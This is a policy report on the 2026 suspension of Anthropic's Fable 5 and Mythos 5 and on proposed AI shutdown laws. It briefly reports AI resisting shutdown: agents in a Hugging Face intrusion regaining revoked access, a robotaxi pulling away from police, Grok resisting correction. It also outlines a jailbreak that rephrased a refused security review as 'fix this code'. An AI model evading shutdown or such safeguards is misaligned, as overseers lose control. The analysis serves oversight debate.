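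Anthropic's decision time is harder to establish because the company hasn't published when it decided to comply. Amodei spoke to Lutnick during the evening. Execution took up to 4 hours 40 minutes if Anthropic decided as soon as it read the letter, or at most 70 minutes if it decided just before posting its notice. The shorter figure seems closer to the time the technical work required, since a developer can close an endpoint in minutes. Anthropic also had to contact its cloud hosts and tell customers what was happening.

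AWS evidently didn't delay the halt for long. Its notice came 36 minutes after Anthropic's, although Anthropic may have asked AWS to act before issuing its own notice. AWS had little to debate, given the government's order.

### The limits of the status notices

The time on a notice can differ from the time the model stopped. Anthropic described the suspension as complete in a notice posted at 8:50 p.m., while Axios reported only that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Access may have ended in stages, or Axios may have given a late estimate. AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, but didn't say when it had finished doing so.

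A notice from further down the chain is even less reliable evidence of when the halt happened. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes customers' requests to AI models, reported at 4:25 a.m. on 13 June that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Treating this as the time of the halt would suggest that the halt took 11 hours.

The other large sellers left thinner records:

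- GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June, with no hour, that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant.
- Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but neither its withdrawal nor its return.
- Microsoft appears to have published no notice with a time. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a consultant's commentary, mentions the model's removal from some of Microsoft's office software.

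Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so Anthropic could stop it there itself. The gap in Microsoft's record therefore matters less than the gap in Google's. Google had to stop the copies it ran, and the public record doesn't show when it did.

Another entry in IsDown's list of Claude incidents (2026) shows that at 10:03 p.m. Anthropic reported elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had handled requests blocked by Fable 5's safeguards. Users displaced by the withdrawal may have overloaded it, but Anthropic gave no cause in that entry, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week.

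### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick's letter, which Mayer Brown classifies as an "is-informed" letter, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model to another country or to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone to be sure of complying.

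Checking nationality would not have been enough to keep all Americans connected, because the letter also covered exports to every destination. Anthropic would also have had to establish where each user was. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

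Lutnick seems to have wanted the wider result. When Amodei told him that evening, "This means we can't have the model out", he replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post preserved in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans at home, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't identify them.

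The halt covered only Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and GitHub told customers that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) noted that Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry on 29 June, while the two newest models were still off sale. Google Cloud added a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

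### What each party did

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Fable 5 on Bedrock, and its researchers found the bypass. As a host, it could have stopped its own copies when it found the bypass, but there is no sign that it did so before Anthropic's request on Friday evening. It then stepped back from the negotiations, according to Herrera and Nolan.

The government could order the halt and threaten civil and criminal penalties, but Anthropic and its hosts had to carry it out.

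Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to act before the letter. According to Nolan, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both sides agree that Anthropic thought the finding was minor and kept the models running until the letter came. Anthropic then complied but publicly disagreed with the order.

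A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had complied with a narrower government request to end Mythos access for a global telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company acted quickly and without any threat of export controls, but the White House told Axios that it had made that threat. Either way, ending one customer's access cost Anthropic far less than withdrawing its newest product.

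### Whether the halt was justified

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. He wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also considered Mythos more capable than any other model on the market. A small failure in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore seem alarming even if nobody had yet used it to do harm, because Fable 5 ran on the same powerful model. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

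Anthropic said at launch that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it had tried to make them narrow or expensive and to catch misuse quickly. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards beforehand. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the firm Luta Security, examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, according to Fortune (2026). In her account, quoted by thezvi, the researchers did the following:

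1. They collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted.
2. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems, and it refused.
3. They asked it to "fix this code", and it complied.
4. Through several manual steps, they turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

The concern is that an attacker could compare the original code with the repaired version, find the flaw and exploit it. But programmers need the same help to protect their own software. Moussouris thought the finding should never have led to export controls.

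Anthropic's later tests support Moussouris's view. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in this result and had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, but the government has not publicly shown that either was wrong.

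These tests do not show whether the same trick would work on harder targets. thezvi proposed testing this on real code with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, to see whether someone using the trick could exploit the flaw with Fable 5. Neither side appears to have published such a test. On the available evidence, the specific finding was a weak reason for a worldwide halt.

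With Mythos 5, officials were uneasy about who was using the model. The bypass gave those users nothing new, since their version already had fewer safeguards. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. By then Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's jailbreak. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the suspicion to confusion with the earlier telecommunications case.

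thezvi thinks the finding is trivial but argues that Anthropic should still have complied sooner, taking Fable 5 down under protest while it tried to change officials' minds. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear technical grounds for doing so. It said the June letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern.

### The staged return

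Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Around 200 firms had been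 using Mythos earlier in the month. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users by name.

Fable 5 took longer. On 27 June the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

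Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry as quickly as possible. GitHub re-enabled it in Copilot the same day. The model had been on sale for about three days before the halt, which lasted about 18 days.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in consultation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the June order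 implied.

A classifier affects far fewer requests than a withdrawal, but Anthropic could not have trained and tested one within 90 minutes. The company might have kept Fable 5 running in the meantime with a cruder filter that sent more programming requests to Opus 4.8. The public record does not show whether the two sides discussed this option on 12 June.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

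- to give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing
- to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry

Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", so these promises probably helped end the controls. Neither side has published a formal list of conditions.

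Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure by Anthropic's account, which says weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale could shorten future arguments about whether to halt a model if governments accept the scores. Anthropic also promised a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

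### What customers and foreign governments concluded

Axios reported that developers' automated work stopped mid-task on 12 June and that companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Alex Stamos, a security executive who organised an open letter against the order, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. These steps protect customers from a repeat of the June order, but they also make a future halt less effective because more users could switch to another model.

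At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, but said this should not become the normal procedure. One person told Axios that the order had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would be afraid to defy the White House.

Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the order also worked against the administration's programme for selling American AI to allies, which President Trump had created in July 2025. Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the administration refused, according to reports collected by thezvi. An official called the idea of exempting any country, even a close ally, "completely illogical".

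Many European politicians took the episode as a lesson about depending on AI that others control. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, Nolan reports. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP and former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive AI. At the G7 summit in France the following week, with Trump present, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

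## Proposed shutdown powers, and what incident records say about the need for them

On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the US government a power specifically for halting AI. They objected that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Britain's Parliament was considering a similar power, and California's legislature had passed a related bill in 2024. None of these proposals had become law by early October, when Perez finished his survey.

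### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill, H.R. 9917, applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company that sells access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year would need the technical ability to:

- stop inference
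- end users' access
- suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to turn this list into binding rules. It would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one function or moving customers to an earlier version, and the risk that a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill requires the department only to consider these points, so the final rules could leave them out.

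The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

| Incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | None |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
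| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

The last category is very broad. Read literally, it could include an agent that deletes a customer's files while pursuing the wrong goal. But the bill requires the Secretary's order to be proportionate, so a small incident should not lead to a full shutdown.

The bill also requires that an incident has already occurred before the Secretary can act, so the power is narrower than its supporters suggest. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In June, nobody had publicly shown that Fable 5 had caused an incident, so the Secretary would probably have had no power under this bill to halt it.

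The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". This might exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running, and the bill doesn't define structured testing. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the Fable 5 withdrawal and the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not have applied to either.

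A company that received an order would have to carry out the following steps "as soon as practicable":

1. Preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of how it has been running.
2. Notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it may affect them.
3. Confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

The department would then check compliance through an audit, telemetry or an inspection. Preserving the weights and records would help investigators find the cause and would let the company restore the model later. However, the bill sets no conditions for resuming service and no expiry date for an order.

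The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait seven days from the order for a decision. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

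Fines could reach $2 million for each day a company violated the act, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from a model could take in more each day than the $20 million it risked in fines. The Attorney General could also sue. Another clause excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might use this clause to avoid a fine.

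### Whether the American bill reaches cloud hosts

Lieu's office describes the bill as a duty on developers, but the definition of a "covered entity" doesn't require a company to have trained the model. The company must operate the technology or a system that incorporates it, make it available to others, and meet the revenue threshold. Applied to the companies that deliver a hosted model, the definition gives these results:

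| Company's role | Operates the model or a system containing it | Offers it to others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that runs its own copies, such as AWS on Bedrock | Yes | Yes | Covered if it earns enough |
| Storefront, such as AWS for Claude Platform on AWS | Arguable | Yes | Uncertain |
| Reseller or application | Arguable | Usually | Uncertain, and few earn enough |
| Company that only rents out servers or buildings | No | No | Not covered |

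Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably meet the revenue threshold for the copies they run. A smaller host might not, and the Secretary could then halt the developer's copies but not that host's. An order applies only to the company that receives it. The developer would have to notify its hosts, but the bill doesn't require them to stop their copies when the developer asks. To repeat the June withdrawal, the Secretary would have to send separate orders to Anthropic and to each host, or rely on the hosts to cooperate.

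The revenue test could also exempt the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If the threshold applies to each model separately, the act would not have required Anthropic to be able to halt Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. If it applies to the combined revenue of a company's qualifying models, revenue from older versions of Claude would probably have brought Anthropic under the act immediately. The department could settle this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

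The bill also doesn't specify whether a developer that has published a model's weights could comply by stopping only its own servers.

### SB 1047 and the British amendment

California's SB 1047 would have covered more of the computing supply. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a training run, the resulting model and every derivative they controlled. Perez notes that the bill extended this duty to operators of computing clusters, so a company that rented enough linked processors to a developer could have been subject to it. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

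SB 1047 did not let an official order such a shutdown in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in the American bill.

In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres use or deploy. Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding the clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its eleven other sponsors included Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs.

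The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- someone or something has compromised a relevant computer network or system
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life

This test requires only a reasonable likelihood of serious harm, whereas the American bill's test for unintended conduct requires the harm to have happened already. It covers people who deliberately use AI to attack a network as well as systems that act on their own.

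Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and rehearse shutdowns regularly. These preparations would address problems that slow a physical halt, such as not knowing in advance which machines to disconnect. After a shutdown, operators could not resume until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

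Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a broader version in the House of Lords. Their clause, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would also apply to companies that provide AI systems to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it could cover a foreign developer. Anyone who failed to make the required preparations could face up to two years in prison, although the clause doesn't expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown direction.

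| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 | British clause, Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to halt | Large companies that run AI systems and sell access to them | Developers and operators of computing clusters | Data-centre operators and providers of widely used AI systems |
| Who could order an emergency halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody | Secretary of State |
| When | After a listed incident | In circumstances the developer describes in advance | When a compromised network poses a catastrophic risk |
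| Does it reach companies that only rent out servers? | No | Yes, if the cluster qualifies | Yes, if they operate the data centre |

### What became of the British bill

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June 2026, four days after Fable 5 went offline (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The House of Commons then passed the bill without the clause, and held no vote at third reading (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

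Peers renewed the call in September, describing the power as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the call on 11 September. The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

By 24 November the bill had returned to the Commons from the Lords. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records a vote by MPs that day on a change to Lords Amendment 33. The bill was therefore not yet law, and there is no sign that peers had added the last-resort clause. Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) reported that, eight days before the vote, a Lords committee had criticised the bill for falling short of the security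 standards the country needed.

The bill does contain other powers that could halt some uses of AI. Part 4 lets the Secretary of State issue directions for national security. In August the government proposed extending these powers to technology suppliers. A senior minister could then order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable and remove installed equipment. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) lists energy, water, transport, health and data centres among the sectors.

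If the supplier were an AI developer, such an order could stop British hospitals and power companies from using its model, while everyone else could keep using it. Cybersecurity minister Liz Lloyd argued that the powers would let the government "act before a threat materialises", which the American bill does not allow.

On 19 October, the government also proposed a clause to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises the clause for giving officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. An inspection could help a minister decide whether to halt a model, but it wouldn't halt the model itself.

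### Objections to shutdown powers

The British government's main objection to a kill switch was that blocking a dangerous model at home would achieve little if the model remained available abroad or someone else developed a similar one. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays this argument from a BBC report. The objection is stronger in Britain than in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In June, an American order cut off British users too, and Britain could not get an exemption.

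A British power would still be useful if the dangerous copy ran in a British data centre. The Lords version also tries to reach foreign providers that serve many British users, but British authorities might struggle to enforce it against a company with no staff or servers in the country. Courts disagree about how far such orders should extend. Perez notes that Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in another case. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports another response to the British proposal, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

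Governments could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that has criticised them. Both proposals try to prevent this through outside review. The American Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials and report to Congress, and the company could go to court. The British clause would require a report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the government's enforcement measures or award compensation.

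Court review may not restrain a determined government. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US judge blocked the government's six-month ban on deepwater drilling. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt. Perez recounts that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Similarly, an AI company might win its case only after its customers had moved to a competitor.

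Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. Under the August proposal, the British government would have to publish a notice that it had issued a direction, but would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked in February whether some part of Parliament would be able to examine directions redacted for security reasons, and the minister answered "Yes". Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later on a point of order, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

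A shutdown mechanism also gives attackers a new target. Someone who stole an official's credentials could use a forged order to stop a service that hospitals depend on. The British clause addresses this risk with secure communication channels and regular exercises. The American bill doesn't specify how a company should verify an order, although the department could cover this in its rules or voluntary standards. The bill also exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information laws, which would make it harder for attackers to learn how the mechanisms work. If the company's own staff carry out the order, they have a chance to spot a forgery, but checking takes time.

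Even a justified halt can damage services that depend on the model. Under the American bill, the department would consider this risk, and the suggested measures include moving customers to a backup system. Such preparation matters because stopping a machine doesn't necessarily make it safe. Perez gives the example of an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. After a fire, firefighters shut down the locomotive, which also cut off air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

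Aviation regulators handle this risk by planning both the stop and the return to service. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. It lifted the ban only after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. The British clause similarly requires an incident report and preventive measures before a data centre reopens.

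The American bill's supporters mainly argue that reliable controls would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared them to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and predicted that developers with good controls would win more customers. Ted Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Neither argument addresses misuse, forged orders or copies abroad.

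### Perez's study of AI incidents

Whether new powers are needed depends partly on why people have failed to stop harmful AI in the past. Perez studied this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 independently, using questions he had fixed in advance:

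1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez excluded 187 incidents in which it was not, leaving 1,213.
2. What, if anything, stopped the system? Withdrawing it after the harm was complete did not count.
3. Could someone have stopped it? If a stop was possible but absent, was the missing element a technology or the legal or institutional authority to use one?

Perez resolved disagreements with rules he had set beforehand and decided many of the difficult cases himself. He found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, no way to stop the system was in place, though one was possible. Authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. He classified no incident as impossible to stop in principle.

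Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops that did happen:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private institution withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism in the system stopped it | 32 |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, illustrates a lack of authority. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but when critics documented errors and racial bias, no institution was responsible for suspending or withdrawing it. The technology was lacking in a 2016 crash, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the driver.

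The overall result hides a large difference between types of system and harm. These are the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent:

| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
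| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |

The first three rows sort the incidents by autonomy and the last four sort the same incidents by harm. Perez calls this comparison exploratory because he had not planned it. His definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as language models with tools.

### How reliable the classifications are

In 80% of the retained incidents, the two models agreed about what had stopped the system. They agreed about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%, which scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing mainly difficult ones, and changed the answers for five. There is no agreement figure for whether authority or technology was missing, although that finding is the most relevant to new laws.

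One of Perez's classification choices strongly favours the legal explanation. He classified deepfakes and similar fabricated content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority, because victims lacked an effective legal remedy across borders. He also recognised that no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand, so another researcher could classify many of these cases as technical. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 cases would make technology the more common missing element, and informational harms alone account for 236 of the 506.

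The database contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, and publicly visible harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be included than less visible failures. A company that quietly stops a system before it does damage is also less likely to appear, so the 80% figure can't show how often people fail to stop dangerous AI in general.

### What the incidents imply for the proposals

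The 506 cases of missing authority support the view that institutions often lack the power to halt harmful AI, but they are much weaker evidence for a shutdown power over frontier models. Homeland Security could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act against COMPAS, and a single deepfake would not normally qualify as a listed incident. Victims of these harms would benefit more from a court or regulator that could stop a particular use.

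For agentic systems, the results seem to favour the other half of the bill, the duty to build the ability to halt. Perez proposes a duty to maintain that ability at each place where someone could halt an agent. But only six of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved software agents, too few to show what hosted frontier models need. The rest involved 15 vehicles, eight robots and one other system. In the Tesla crash, the car needed to recognise a lorry in time to brake, so the ability to stop inference on a distant server would not have saved the driver.

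Chatbots appear more often, accounting for 18 of the 51 physical-harm cases with missing technology, mostly involving self-harm or medical advice. A halt much narrower than a national shutdown could help in these cases. California's PAUSE Act, which also did not become law, would have required companion chatbots to stop replying when a user gave a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours. The conversation could not resume until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do.

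The incidents also provide little evidence about AI that resists shutdown, one of the American bill's main concerns. Perez found only two examples. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. His data end before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which agents regained access after staff had revoked their credentials. Older incidents are a poor guide to how often more capable agents will resist shutdown.

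The database also cannot measure the harm done by mistaken shutdowns, because it only collects harms in which AI played a part. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 would probably not qualify as an incident, because users' losses came from a government order.
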